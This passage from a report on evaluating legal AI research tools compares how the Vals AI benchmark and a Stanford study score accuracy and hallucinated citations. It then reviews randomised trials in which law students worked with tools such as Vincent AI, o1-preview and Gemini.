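| Correct, cites the expected case and one that does not support the answer | 1 | Hallucinated, if the bad citation supports a key point |
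| Correct, cites nothing | 0 | Incomplete |
| Wrong, cites the expected statute | Up to 3 | Hallucinated |

Suppose a tool gives ten correct answers, five citing the expected statute and five citing a superseded version. Vals AI would give it an average mark of 2.5 out of 3 and report 83% for authoritativeness, while Magesh and colleagues would report that half of its answers were hallucinated.

The accuracy scores differ in a similar way. Under the Vals AI rules, an answer with a minor factual error can still earn two of the three marks, while the Stanford team would have marked it incorrect. The difference between Lexis+ AI's 65% in 2024 and Counsel Stack's 81% in 2025 therefore doesn't measure progress in legal AI, though some progress is likely given how much the underlying models have improved.

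The questions also differed, because Vals AI told each product where to look, for example in California primary law or federal case law. That removed much of the risk of relying on the wrong jurisdiction, which was one of the main things Magesh and colleagues wanted to test. Neither study allowed follow-up questions, although lawyers often ask them.

The Stanford scheme is the better model for groundedness because it counts a bad citation as a failure instead of averaging it with good ones. A future test should also follow the Vals AI design by hiding from graders which product they are grading and by having lawyers answer the same questions. Without the lawyers' answers, we can't tell whether a hallucination rate of 17% is worse than the rate at which busy lawyers miscite cases.

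### Trials with people using the tools

A lawyer may catch a tool's mistakes before they reach a client, or may miss them. Researchers can measure how well lawyer and tool perform together with a randomised trial, which assigns access to AI by chance. The trial most relevant to legal research, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, gave upper-level law students six legal tasks. One group used a 2024 version of Vincent AI, the RAG product that vLex later withdrew from the Vals AI study. Another used o1-preview, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, and a third used no AI.

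Both tools significantly improved the quality of the students' work. Earlier research on GPT-4 had found mostly gains in speed. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a 2024 trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz with 59 law students, in which access to GPT-4 made drafting much faster but changed its quality little or not at all. The improvement with o1-preview suggests that better models can raise the quality of legal work even without a legal database. But a memo's quality depends on much more than its citations, so higher quality does not show that the work was better grounded.

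A newer trial tested whether using AI harms students' own reasoning. The blog Midwest Frontier AI reports that Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz published it in April 2026, and that it involved about 100 law students and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One group used AI from the start, and the other used it only to edit a finished memo. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who used AI early did better on later work, even after the researchers took it away. According to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*, the students worked from materials they had to synthesise and apply to a client's problem. The trial therefore tested legal reasoning more than finding legal authority, so it is weak evidence about research tools.

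How a tool presents its sources may matter as much as what it writes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* also describes a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, in which 206 law students read legal complaints with different kinds of AI help. Highlighting passages in the complaint cut the time they needed by 30%, with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone saved no time and did not improve the work. This may be because a student who doubts a summary still has to find the passage behind it, while a highlight already marks the text to check.
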